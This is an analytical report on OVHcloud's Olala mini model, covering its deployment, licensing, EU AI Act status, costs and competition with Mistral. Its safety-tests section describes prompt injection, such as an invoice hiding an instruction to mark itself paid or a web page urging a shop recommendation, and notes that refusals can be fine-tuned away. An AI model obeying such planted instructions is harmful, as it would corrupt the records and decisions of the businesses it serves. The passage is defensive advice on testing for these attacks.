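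In k33g_org's first example, the software shows the answer only once the model has finished it, and on a processor this can feel so long that the user wonders whether anything is happening. k33g_org recommends streaming the answer and switching off reasoning. Streaming displays the text as the model writes it, which doesn't make the model faster but lets the user start reading sooner. Switching off reasoning saves time because the model otherwise writes out its thinking first. Olala mini has four reasoning levels, from disabled to high, so users can choose how long to wait, though a model usually gives worse answers to hard questions without reasoning.

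Most people who run models on their own machines use llama.cpp, a free program, or tools such as Ollama and LM Studio, but none of these three could load Olala mini on 21 November. They need specific code for each kind of layer, and nobody had yet added the code for Olala mini's design to the official versions. OVHcloud's laboratory supplied a modified copy (a fork) of llama.cpp, which users have to build themselves.

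This takes a hobbyist a few minutes. It's a bigger problem for a bank, because its security team has to approve a fork that one small laboratory maintains, and the laboratory has to keep copying in fixes from the official program. Mistral's open models are easier to adopt in this respect. Red Hat, whose software many large companies use on their servers, publishes instructions for deploying the Mistral 3 family, including the small Ministral 3 models, in its own AI product. OVHcloud could remove much of this disadvantage by getting its code accepted into the official llama.cpp. New designs often spend some time outside the official program first.

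### What Qwant's use shows

The French search engine Qwant uses Olala mini for its "flash answers", short AI-written replies to searches. ICTjournal reports that the model is already in production there. Qwant is the only customer deployment named in OVHcloud's announcement, and it has ties to OVHcloud. Synfonium, a company that Octave Klaba set up with his brother Miroslaw, took over Qwant in 2023. Qwant's decision to adopt the model is therefore weak evidence that an unconnected customer would do the same.

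Debeugny told Monde Numérique that the team had specialised the model for Qwant, cutting response times by 20 per cent and running costs by two-thirds at equivalent quality. He did not describe a test of quality, and OVHcloud did not name the earlier model in its announcement.

The gains are hard to judge without knowing which model Qwant used before. An ordinary model with 7 billion parameters would have done about seven times as much arithmetic per token as Olala mini, and one with 24 billion would have done 24 times as much. In either case, a threefold saving would be unsurprising, and Qwant might have got it from any small mixture-of-experts model. If the earlier model was already small and efficient, cutting its cost by two thirds would be impressive.

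The cost fell much more than the response time, probably in part because some of a user's wait goes on the search itself and on sending data back and forth, which a new model does not change. Cost depends more on how many requests one chip can handle at once, and Olala mini's small cache should increase that number. Qwant may also have moved to cheaper chips, in which case the model explains only part of the saving.

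The specialisation further complicates the comparison, because a model fine-tuned for one task can match a much larger general model at that task, regardless of who trained the base model. To find out what Olala mini itself contributed, Qwant would have to fine-tune another open model of the same size on the same examples, run both on the same chips, and have people judge the answers without knowing which model produced them.

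LeMagIT's *Avec Olala, OVH se prépare à se jeter dans le grand bain* (2026) takes the deployment as proof that the model is useful. This is partly right, because a search engine receives all kinds of questions, and a model that often crashed or wrote nonsense would not last long there. But writing a short reply to a search is easier if, as in most such features, the model condenses web pages that the search has already found. The model then has to write readable text but needs little knowledge of its own.

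### Test scores

On 19 November, Goodtech pointed out that OVHcloud had not yet published scores comparing Olala mini with competitors of similar size. This remark applies to the launch announcement, since Goodtech wrote it hours before the model and its technical report went online. Still, developers usually put strong results in the announcement, and OVHcloud chose to promote speed and cost. It also plans to improve mathematical reasoning in the next version, which suggests that it sees a weakness there.

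How good any scores from OVHcloud look will depend heavily on which competitors it picks. A mixture-of-experts model can be measured by its total parameters or by the smaller number it uses for each token, and a seller can choose competitors using whichever size is more flattering. The table compares Olala mini with four open models. Two of them, Arcee's Trinity Nano and IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny, are also mixtures of experts. The other two, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, use all their parameters for every token.

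| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for 16-bit parameters | Arithmetic per token, relative to Olala mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olala mini | 7 billion | 1 billion | 14 GB | 1 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 7 billion | 1 billion | 14 GB | 1 |
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 12 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 |

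By a crude rule of thumb, a mixture of experts performs about as well as an ordinary model whose size is the square root of total times active parameters. For Olala mini, that is √(7 × 1), or about 2.6 billion parameters. It should therefore perform worse than Ministral 3 8B, which needs about the same memory, but coming close would be a good result because Olala mini does much less arithmetic. Beating an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters would mean very little. The comparison should also include the small models in Google's Gemma family, with models sorted by memory for customers with small machines and by arithmetic for those with many users.

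Granite 4.0 H Tiny is the most useful comparison for Olala mini. IBM released it in October 2025, more than a year before Olala mini, and it has the same two sizes. Most of its layers use Mamba-2, the predecessor of the layer in Olala mini. If Olala mini scores clearly higher, OVHcloud's newer design or its training data has produced an improvement. If it doesn't, a European customer could have had the same abilities a year earlier from an American open-weight model, in a format that llama.cpp already reads.

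Outsiders should rerun the tests too, since one suspicious test score decided the comparison between the team's earlier Dragon model and Qwen3-4B. OVHcloud has published Olala mini, so they can. A good set of tests would cover knowledge, mathematics and code, in French as well as English. It would also check whether the model can find facts in texts close to 32,000 tokens long, where the design is most likely to fail.

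General scores matter less to some of the customers Debeugny has in mind. A bank that wants to interpret payment messages can test the model on a few thousand of its own, have staff write the correct interpretations, and count the model's mistakes. Identity papers are harder because k33g_org's list of the model's capabilities includes chatting, following instructions, calling tools and reasoning, but not looking at images. Another program would presumably have to turn a scanned passport into text first, and its mistakes would also affect the results.

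### The word "agentic"

OVHcloud says Olala mini shows that European companies can "train agentic LLMs from scratch". Such a model needs tool calling to work through a task in several steps. OVHcloud's *AI Endpoints* describes tool calling as calling functions that the customer defines, to fetch data or trigger actions. For example, if an employee asks whether a supplier's invoice is still unpaid, the model could call a function to look up the invoice.

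1. The customer's software sends the model the question and a list of available functions, one of which looks up an invoice by its number.
2. The model writes a call in a fixed format, containing the function's name and the invoice number.
3. The software runs the function and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the result, then either writes another call or answers the employee.

Olala mini can do this, according to the model card as k33g_org relays it. The card's claim is about the format of the call, and a model can write a correctly formatted call with the wrong invoice number.

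Researchers have tests for this. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard checks whether a model picks the right function and fills in the right values. τ-bench has the model handle simulated customer service requests, then checks whether the database is correct. Terminal-Bench gives the model tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer. OVHcloud's announcement gives no results from tests of this kind to support the label.

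A small model can be good at single calls and still be a poor agent, because errors accumulate over a long task. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the task 82 per cent of the time.

For now, "agentic" mostly describes what OVHcloud wants the model family to become. The uses Debeugny listed, such as sorting documents and reading payment messages, take one step each, and so do flash answers if they work as described above. According to ICTjournal, models specialised in agentic work for businesses are not due until version 2.0.

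The 32,000-token context window is a further limit. It holds about 24,000 English words or, at 10 tokens a line, 3,200 lines of code. An agent has to fit its instructions, tool descriptions, reasoning and the results of earlier calls into this window. If the instructions and final answer take 3,000 tokens and each step takes 600 for reasoning and the call, the model can take 29 steps when each result is a database record of 400 tokens. It can take 11 steps with short reports of 2,000 tokens and 3 with web pages of 8,000 tokens.

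Developers can make room for longer tasks by having the software delete or summarise old results, but this may remove a detail the model needs later. Looking up an invoice and drafting a reminder would fit easily, but fixing a fault in a large program usually would not, because the model has to read many files to find the one to change.

### What a small model says about a large one

Olala mini is good evidence that the laboratory can build a model from start to finish. The team prepared the training text, trained a model with an unusual design on several machines, turned it into an assistant with adjustable reasoning, and got it working in a public product.

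A model with 100 billion parameters poses problems that the team could largely avoid with Olala mini. Training a model takes much more memory than running it, typically about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores corrections to the parameters and running averages of those corrections. Olala mini needs about 112 GB, which fits on two chips with 80 GB each. The larger model needs 1.6 terabytes, or at least 20 such chips before counting any working space. The team would have to spread the experts over several servers, and tokens would then travel between servers at every layer. A slow network, or a router that sends too many tokens to the same few experts, would leave chips idle. With 10 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the final training run would also take twenty times as much computing as Olala mini's, if Olala mini trained on 10 trillion tokens.

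The team trained Olala mini on public supercomputers run by others, so the model doesn't show how well OVHcloud operates such machines itself. Nanos, Nishball and Patel review the company's AI chip rental service in *OVHcloud* and rate it "Underperforming". The most modern chip they found there was the PCIe version of the H100, which is meant more for single servers than for large training clusters. They think OVHcloud could quickly improve its rating by adding modern chips and security attestation. It would need modern chips anyway to train a large model on its own premises.

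LeMagIT describes Olala mini as both Dragon LLM's last model and OVHcloud's first, and says the laboratory wants to offer a European alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic's Mythos. The team began the model before the purchase, so it is weak evidence of how well OVHcloud manages a project of that size.

The most useful evidence would be a scaling curve. Developers train several small models with the same recipe, measure each one's prediction error L, and fit a formula such as:

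L = E + A / Cᵅ

C is the amount of training compute, E is the error that more compute cannot remove, and A and α describe how quickly the remaining error shrinks as compute grows. If the small models fall closely on the curve, the developer can predict the error of a model that takes twenty times as much compute, and stop the larger run early if its error departs from the prediction. Dragon's 3-billion-parameter model and Olala mini cannot provide such a curve because they have different designs. OVHcloud would need to publish results for at least three or four sizes of the Olala design so that outsiders could judge the recipe before the company spends tens of millions of euros on it.

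## Open release, training data and the EU AI Act

Outsiders can download Olala mini, test it and build on it, but they probably can't repeat its training, because OVHcloud did not list training data or training code among the four things that come with the model. The list does include documentation of compliance with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

| Item | On OVHcloud's list | What an outsider can do with it |
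|---|---|---|
| Weights of the finished model | Yes | Run, test and adapt the model |
| Pre-trained base model | Yes | Fine-tune without first undoing OVHcloud's later training |
| Technical report | Yes | Study the design and OVHcloud's own results |
| AI Act documents | Yes | See how OVHcloud says it complies |
| Training data | No | Search it for private or copyrighted text |
| Training code | No | Repeat the training or test changes to it |

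The code for running the model is also public, in the modified version of llama.cpp that k33g_org used. Debeugny told Monde Numérique that the laboratory was launching five models in all, including variants for translation and summarising.

### What the licence permits

OVHcloud chose Apache 2.0, a standard software licence from 2004, for Olala mini. Anyone may use, change, share and sell the model without paying. Those who share it must include the licence text, keep existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. A bank that fine-tunes the model can keep its version private, and a software company can sell its version under different terms.

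The licence also lets users use any OVHcloud patents that the model necessarily relies on, which is useful because the design is so unusual. A user who sues somebody for patent infringement over the model loses that permission. OVHcloud gives no warranty and no right to use its trademarks. It also cannot grant rights it does not hold, so if the model reproduces a passage from a novel, the novelist's copyright still applies.

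The permission is irrevocable for this version, but OVHcloud can choose other terms for the next one. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, did so in 2026. Raschka's gallery lists a Tencent model with 770 billion parameters under an Apache licence in August, and one of the same size under Tencent's own licence in November.

### Open weights and open source

OVHcloud calls Olala mini open source, and Goodtech described the release as completely open. Debeugny's own term, "open weight", is more accurate. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. That definition requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, so a detailed technical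 report could meet the data requirement, but OVHcloud would also have to publish its training code.

Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that weights are "only a shallow snapshot" of how a developer trained a model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases more than OVHcloud does for a model of the same size, which has 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. Ai2's *OLMoE 1B 7B 0125 Instruct* has the same licence as OVHcloud's model and links to public code for training, fine-tuning and evaluation.

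OVHcloud may have a good reason to withhold the training data. EU copyright law lets companies copy web pages for analysis unless the owner has objected, but this exception does not let them republish the pages. Training code does not raise this problem, and keeping it private mainly protects the laboratory's lead over competitors, which is understandable for a company that sells its expertise.

### What is known about the training data

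In June, Klaba mentioned synthetic data as one reason for falling costs and promised not to train on client data. The list of materials in the launch announcement does not include sources for the text.

Olala mini's vocabulary has 151,936 entries, according to Raschka, the same number as Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The team probably reused Alibaba's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Reusing a tokeniser is common and doesn't contradict OVHcloud's claim to have trained the model from scratch, because a tokeniser contains none of the model's parameters. The tokeniser also doesn't show which texts the team used for training.

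#### Could a customer check the promise?

A customer could test the promise on a future model by planting text before training starts. It would store 100 invented sentences, each containing a random number, on OVHcloud's servers and keep 100 similar sentences elsewhere. After the release, it would measure the probability the model assigns to each sentence. If the sentences on OVHcloud's servers score clearly higher as a group, the model was probably trained on them. Open weights make this test easier because users can compute the exact probabilities.

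Finding no difference would prove much less, because a large model retains little of a text it was trained on only once. OVHcloud could therefore break the promise and still pass the test. It is also too late to test Olala mini this way, unless somebody planted sentences in time. Customers depend mainly on their contracts and on EU data protection law, which forbids a hosting company from using personal data in customers' files for its own purposes without a legal basis.

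It is also unclear what counts as client data. Files on a rented server surely do, but prompts typed into an AI service might not. This will matter more if OVHcloud builds the programming assistants described in The Brussels Times' *French company launches AI model Olala* (2026), because a developer's corrections to an assistant's code are valuable training material.

Debeugny also offers to specialise the model with a company's own data. This doesn't break the promise if the customer asks for it and OVHcloud keeps the result separate from its general models. But the specialised model may reproduce some of that data, so the contract should specify who can run the model and who keeps a copy.

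### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The Commission can impose stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", those powerful or widespread enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

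| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

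A developer gets the open-source exemption if its licence lets people use, change and share the model freely, and if it publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. Apache 2.0 meets the licence condition. The exemption does not require developers to publish training data or code, so the Act's test is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's.

A developer can lose the exemption by charging for a model. OVHcloud plans to sell access by the token and to charge for specialisation. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer can sell services alongside an open model and keep the exemption, provided that people can still use the model without buying them. OVHcloud's plan seems to meet this condition, since anybody can download Olala mini and run it elsewhere.

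Of the developer's duties, the public summary reveals the most about the training data. Under the Commission's template, developers disclose the main public datasets, the most heavily used web domains and any synthetic data, and state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model or with their other services. If Olala mini falls under these rules, OVHcloud has to make that statement publicly, and a false one could lead to a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For OVHcloud, 3 per cent of revenue is more than twice the fixed sum. Klaba's promise would therefore carry more weight in the summary than in an interview, although the template covers categories of data and not the texts themselves.

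### Where Olala mini falls

The guidelines treat a model that generates text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter and token, Olala mini reaches this line at:

10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹³ tokens, or about 17 trillion

If pre-training used 10 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier for the cost estimate, it took 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 60 per cent of the 10²³ FLOP threshold. In the table, the token counts for Olala mini and the two unnamed models are assumptions. The figures for Olmo Hybrid come from Ai2, and those for Trinity Large come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*.

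| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Multiple of 10²³ | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olala mini | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| Olala mini | 1 billion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Larger model | 10 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 12 | 12% |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 13 | 13% |
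| Larger model without experts | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 120 | 120% |

Olmo Hybrid is about the same total size as Olala mini and was trained on fewer tokens than assumed here for Olala mini, but it is well over the legal threshold because it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore stay below the threshold when an ordinary model of the same size exceeds it.

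The estimate for Olala mini leaves out some computing that counts under the guidelines, such as fine-tuning and the developer's own generation of synthetic data. Generating 2 trillion tokens of synthetic data with a model that has 10 billion active parameters would take 4 × 10²² FLOP. Adding this to a 10-trillion-token training run would bring Olala mini's total to 10²³ FLOP.

The threshold is also only a guideline. A recital of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Olala mini has nearly seven times as many parameters, and it can chat, reason and call tools, so OVHcloud was sensible to publish AI Act documents whatever the model's token count. Publishing them doesn't show that the model crossed the threshold, because banks and public bodies would probably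 ask for such documents anyway.

Customers who fine-tune the model are unlikely to become its legal developer. The guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the original training compute, or about 3.3 trillion tokens of further training for this model. A bank that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens would use 0.01 per cent of the original compute.

#### The line for systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 10 billion active parameters would cross the general-purpose threshold after 1.7 trillion tokens and the systemic-risk threshold after 167 trillion. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take less than an eighth of the compute that triggers the systemic-risk presumption. Even if Olala mini had used all the computing time from the 7 million euros in grants, at the speed of the Luciole run, its training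 would have used at most about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Klaba's budget could in principle pay for a training run that exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. At the same speed, reaching it would take 14 million GPU-hours and cost 28 to 42 million euros. That is a third to a half of the 87 million euros estimated earlier for research and training compute, which would leave unusually little for experiments.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. The Act presumes that a model has high reach once its developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. OVHcloud has 1.7 million customers, and The Brussels Times reports that Klaba is aiming for 100 million users, with no date given. Reach alone would hardly justify designating a model as weak as Olala mini, but it might count for more with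 a capable successor.

### Safety tests

OVHcloud's list of materials includes no separate safety evaluation, and neither ICTjournal nor The Brussels Times mentions one in its launch report. Unless a model is found to pose systemic risk, the Act does not require OVHcloud to run adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model do harm. Outsiders can run their own tests because they have the weights.

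For a model of this size, the main practical danger is probably prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in a text that the model will read. A fraudulent invoice might include an instruction to mark it as paid, or a web page read by a search engine's model might include one to recommend a particular shop. A weak model that can act on a company's database may do more damage this way than a strong one that can only chat. Before giving Olala mini access to any tools, customers should test it with such documents in their own language.

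Tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests would be less informative, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, and OVHcloud also published the base model, which has had no assistant training. It makes more sense to assess what an open model could help someone do once its safeguards are removed.

OVHcloud cannot recall copies of the model that others have downloaded. If someone finds next year that the model leaks personal data, OVHcloud can publish a corrected version and delete the old one from Hugging Face, but the downloaded copies will keep working. On its own hosted service, it could replace the faulty model for every customer in a day.

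### How far to open larger models

The case for releasing models of this size is strong. Customers can keep confidential documents on their own machines, and researchers can check OVHcloud's claims. Debeugny hopes that a community of users will report problems and help improve the models. Someone planning a crime gains almost nothing from the release, because open models of the same size, and far stronger ones, were already available.

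Version 2.0, which is to exceed 100 billion parameters, should also be compared with existing models. Raschka's gallery already lists many open models above that size, up to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 2.8 trillion. A general Olala model that did no better than these would add little risk, even though nobody could withdraw it once it was released.

The specialised versions call for more caution. According to ICTjournal, OVHcloud plans models for both defensive and offensive cybersecurity. Companies use offensive tools to break into their own systems and find weaknesses before criminals do, but a criminal could use the same model against them. Training a fairly small model specifically for offensive cybersecurity might make it better at this than much larger general models, and compute thresholds would not cover it.

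OVHcloud could deal with this by releasing the general model and offering the offensive one only on its own servers, to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Some security teams would object that they can't send details of their weaknesses to an outside service. OVHcloud could install the model on their premises under contract, but this would raise the risk of a leak. Before publishing the weights, it should at least have independent testers compare the model with the best open models on real attack tasks, since a bad result after the release would come too late to act on.

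## How OVHcloud compares with Mistral

Mistral has already released a model ten times as large as the one OVHcloud hopes to build next. That model, Large 4, has a trillion parameters, and Mistral published its weights in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). OVHcloud is the older and more established business, with data centres on four continents.

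| | OVHcloud | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1999 | 2023 |
| Largest model of its own | Olala mini, 7 billion parameters (November 2026) | Large 4, 1 trillion parameters (October 2026) |
| Coding product | Planned (November 2026) | Vibe |
| Staff | About 3,000 (May 2026) | No figure in its August 2026 plan |
| Revenue | 1.145 billion euros (year to August 2026) | No figure in its August 2026 plan |
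| Net profit | 9.4 million euros (year to August 2026) | No figure in its August 2026 plan |
| Funding | No plan to raise money for AI (November 2026) | Raised 3 billion euros (September 2026) |
| Electrical capacity | 250 MW connected, 140 MW in use (October 2026) | Up to 1 GW planned by 2030 (August 2026) |
| Customers | 1.7 million in over 140 countries (November 2026) | Large companies such as the shipping group CMA CGM (August 2026) |

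The staff figure comes from OVHcloud's *Investors Relations*. OVHcloud is publicly listed and has to publish detailed accounts. Mistral is not listed, and it is much easier to find what investors paid for its shares than how its business is doing.

### Models and products

Mistral has a range of models. The website that carries Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* advertises Medium 3.5, Small 4, OCR 4 for reading documents, and Voxtral TTS for turning text into speech. Customers can use Studio to build and test AI agents, and Forge to train their own models. Vibe is an agent for long tasks, and its coding version works in a programmer's editor, at the command line or in the background.

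Large 4 and Olala mini hardly compete. Large 4 takes up 2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, and even at 4 bits it needs at least seven 80 GB chips. Somebody who wants a model for a laptop will compare Olala mini with Mistral's small Ministral 3 models.

Mistral's range of models matters more when a customer's needs grow, because the customer can move from a small model to a larger one from the same developer. An OVHcloud customer who outgrows Olala mini has to switch to another developer's model, although OVHcloud may well be able to host it.

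The Brussels Times reported that OVHcloud also wants to build coding tools on Olala, similar to Vibe, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Olala mini's context window of 32,000 tokens is too small for much coding work, so the tools will probably need the larger model OVHcloud has yet to train, or another developer's open model until then.

### Mistral's 3 billion euros

In September 2026 Mistral raised 3 billion euros, a record for the company, in a round led by South Korea's Samsung, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Kitson's *Mistral raises €3bn at a valuation of €21bn* (2026) lists the other investors as PSG Equity, an existing shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, managed by the Swedish firm EQT. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) puts the company's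 value at 21.3 billion euros. That valuation includes the new money, so the investors' 3 billion bought about 14 per cent of Mistral.

Mistral was already discussing a valuation of roughly €20 billion before the US order of 12 June, which cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models. Earlier that day, *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on the talks. The price was nearly double Mistral's valuation of the previous September. Investors had evidently decided that Mistral was worth far more before the dispute gave European customers a new reason to buy from it.

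The sum would pay for fifteen to twenty frontier projects at the 150 to 200 million euros that Klaba thinks each now costs. It equals about eight years of OVHcloud's capital spending. Mistral can afford several failed training runs, but one expensive failure would seriously set back OVHcloud's laboratory.

### Mistral moves into data centres

Mistral plans to spend on computing capacity as well as models. In August, Mistral AI (2026) set out a plan to build up to 1 GW of capacity by 2030. Most of its customers run its models in their own data centres or on cloud services they already use. Mistral now wants to supply more of the computing itself, which brings it into OVHcloud's business at the same time as OVHcloud moves into building models.

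Part of the offer is already on sale. Customers can choose whether Mistral processes their requests in Europe or the United States, although some data may still go to subcontractors outside that region. Priority Tier, a service still in public preview, adds a contractual commitment on availability.

To pay for new capacity, Mistral is recruiting large companies that will commit to buying computing for several years.

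1. A company makes a multi-year commitment and receives European Compute Units in return.
2. Mistral adds up the commitments, which help it decide how much capacity to build and where.
3. The company uses its units for any of the products on Mistral Compute, and can change the mix as its needs change.

The commitments should also make it easier for Mistral to borrow, because a lender can see who will use the data centres. Mistral will need the loans. Suppose that each AI chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, and costs 30,000 euros. A gigawatt would then power 500,000 chips. Before any spending on buildings, the chips would cost 15 billion euros, which is five times what Mistral raised in September.

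The companies quoted in the plan support it warmly but give no amounts. The chip-equipment maker ASML calls Mistral's project one of the most important for Europe's next generation, but it is also a big shareholder in Mistral. CMA CGM's statement is better evidence of demand because it describes thousands of employees already using Mistral's technology. Amadeus, which supplies software to the travel industry, praises long commitments but doesn't say how large its own is. "Up to 1 GW" is best read as a ceiling that depends on how many such customers sign.

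If Mistral reached the ceiling, it would have four times the electrical capacity that OVHcloud has connected in 27 years. But Mistral Compute is for AI, while OVHcloud's customers also rent space for websites, databases, email and backups, which they have little reason to move to Mistral.

OVHcloud is most exposed to competition from Mistral in public cloud, its fastest-growing business. Public cloud revenue was 255.1 million euros in the last financial year, up 18.9 per cent on a comparable basis, according to EconoTimes' *OVHcloud Reports 110 MW Available as AI Model Timetable Diverges* (2026). If European companies take their new AI projects to Mistral, OVHcloud could lose much of its future growth even if it keeps its existing customers.

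### How a free model could earn money

Olala mini is free to download, so OVHcloud has to charge for something that goes with it. The simplest option is to rent out the computers that run it. On its blog, OVHcloud showed how to start a small open model from Hugging Face on its AI Deploy service with one command, which requests Nvidia L40S graphics processors. The customer pays for the machine, so OVHcloud earns the same whether the model came from Meta, Mistral or its own laboratory.

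Olala mini is an awkward product for this business because it needs so little computing. A customer who runs it on an office PC pays OVHcloud nothing, and one who switches to it from a large model may rent fewer chips. Qwant's running costs fell by two thirds, a saving that would mean lower sales for a company renting out chips by the hour.

OVHcloud can instead run the model itself and charge by the token. A cautious assumption for a model with 1 billion active parameters is that one chip generates 5,000 tokens per second across all users, or 18 million an hour. If the chip costs 2.50 euros an hour, OVHcloud would cover that cost by charging about 14 cents per million tokens.

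Because other cloud companies can host the same model, competition should push its price down towards the cost of the chip. OVHcloud might run the model slightly more efficiently because its own engineers designed it, but it also publishes the software, so this advantage may not last.

Coding tools and office software offer better margins, because customers pay for a finished product and can't easily compare its price with the cost of a chip. If a million people paid 10 euros a month, OVHcloud would earn 120 million euros a year, about a tenth of its current revenue. But model quality matters most in this part of the market. A company that employs programmers has good reason to pay extra for a better assistant, since an hour of a programmer's time costs far more than the tokens.

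The model could also attract customers who then buy other services. A developer who tries Olala mini on OVHcloud's servers may go on to pay for storage and a database. This is probably how a free model would help OVHcloud most, but it will be hard to show in the accounts because nobody records why a customer chose a particular cloud.

### Can OVHcloud pay for it without raising money?

Klaba told AFP that OVHcloud, unlike most AI startups, was already profitable and did not plan to raise funds for its new strategy, according to The Brussels Times. But its net profit of 9.4 million euros was less than one cent per euro of revenue. It had earned 0.4 million the previous year, according to Boursorama's *OVH améliore sa rentabilité sur son exercice 2026* (2026).

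OVHcloud prefers to highlight a much larger number, its adjusted EBITDA of 480.5 million euros. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and the gradual loss of value of equipment, so it leaves out a cloud company's main cost, which is replacing its servers. OVHcloud spent 372.9 million euros on capital investment that year, which left 107.6 million for interest, tax and other payments.

After those payments, the company reported free cash flow of 24.7 million euros, its first positive figure since it went public. OVHcloud excluded 49.5 million euros' worth of components from that figure because it needed them for the following year and had bought them early, as memory and disk prices were rising. With that spending included, free cash flow was minus 24.8 million euros. The adjustment is defensible, since OVHcloud should have less to buy in 2027, but the company has already spent the money.

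A project costing 150 to 200 million euros would therefore need six to eight times the cash OVHcloud reported having left over. To find the money without selling shares, the company would have to grow, borrow, or buy fewer servers.

Revenue growth will help a little. OVHcloud aims to increase revenue by at least 10 per cent in 2027, according to Telecompaper, after 10.5 per cent growth in the last quarter. That would bring annual revenue to about 1.26 billion euros, and capital spending to about 410 million euros if it stayed at last year's share of revenue. Spread over three years, Klaba's project would take 12 to 16 per cent of that capital spending each year, which looks manageable. In a single year it would take 37 to 49 per cent, and OVHcloud would have to delay many of the servers its customers need.

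OVHcloud can still borrow, but less comfortably than before. In October 2025 it had net debt of 1.1 billion euros and said it had 242 million euros available to fund expansion through 2030, according to Investing.com's *OVHcloud shares tumble as record revenue fails to offset soft growth guidance* (2025). A frontier project would have used 62 to 83 per cent of that 242 million. By February 2026 net debt had risen to 1.27 billion euros.

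OVHcloud's shareholders may also be less patient than Mistral's. OVHcloud's shares fell by around 18 per cent on the day of that report, after the company forecast slower growth than investors had hoped. A founder who wants to spend several years training a model has to defend the cost each time the company reports results. OVHcloud is next due to report on 7 January 2027, when it publishes its first-quarter revenue.

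Klaba's statement is credible for small models, which cost little and have so far relied on public supercomputers. It is also credible for a larger model if OVHcloud builds it slowly. It would be hard to believe if he wanted to keep up with Mistral, which has 3 billion euros of outside funding to spend.

### A hundred million users

Klaba also told AFP that OVHcloud was aiming for 100 million users, but gave no date. The company has 1.7 million customers, so each would have to bring 59 users on average. Klaba argued that the company was not starting from scratch, because it already had those customers and a known brand.

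The number of Olala users depends heavily on who counts as one. OVHcloud's new office suite, OVHai Workspace, has Olala mini built in and is available in France as a free early version, according to Telecompaper's *OVHcloud confirms AI shift with pre-release of OVHai Workspace*. If OVHcloud counted everyone with one of its mailboxes as soon as it added an AI button, the number could rise very quickly. Counting people who see an Olala answer on Qwant would also raise it, but neither increase would show that many people had chosen the model.

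Computing power would not be much of an obstacle. If 100 million people each asked Olala mini for ten 400-token answers a month, about 30 chips running around the clock at 5,000 tokens per second each could generate them all. Perhaps 100 chips could handle peak demand, which OVHcloud can easily afford.

Programmers would be far more expensive to serve. Suppose a million programmers have assistants that each write 200,000 tokens a day, using a model with 10 billion active parameters instead of 1 billion. If each chip generated 500 tokens per second, OVHcloud would need about 4,600 chips even if demand never varied. At 30,000 euros each, the chips would cost nearly 140 million euros. Each programmer would use about 15,000 times as much computing as a light user, and would presumably pay for it.

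The target of 100 million users is a poor measure of success, at least until OVHcloud defines a user and sets a date. The number of people paying for a product built on Olala would be much more informative.

### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

The roadmap that OVHcloud published with Olala mini is easier to check.

| Version | Date | What OVHcloud plans | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 November 2026 | 7 billion parameters, window of 32,000 tokens | Released |
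| 1.1 | By the end of 2026 | Window of 128,000 tokens, better mathematical reasoning | No sign of a release |
| 2.0 | None given | Specialised models, at least 100 billion parameters | Planned |

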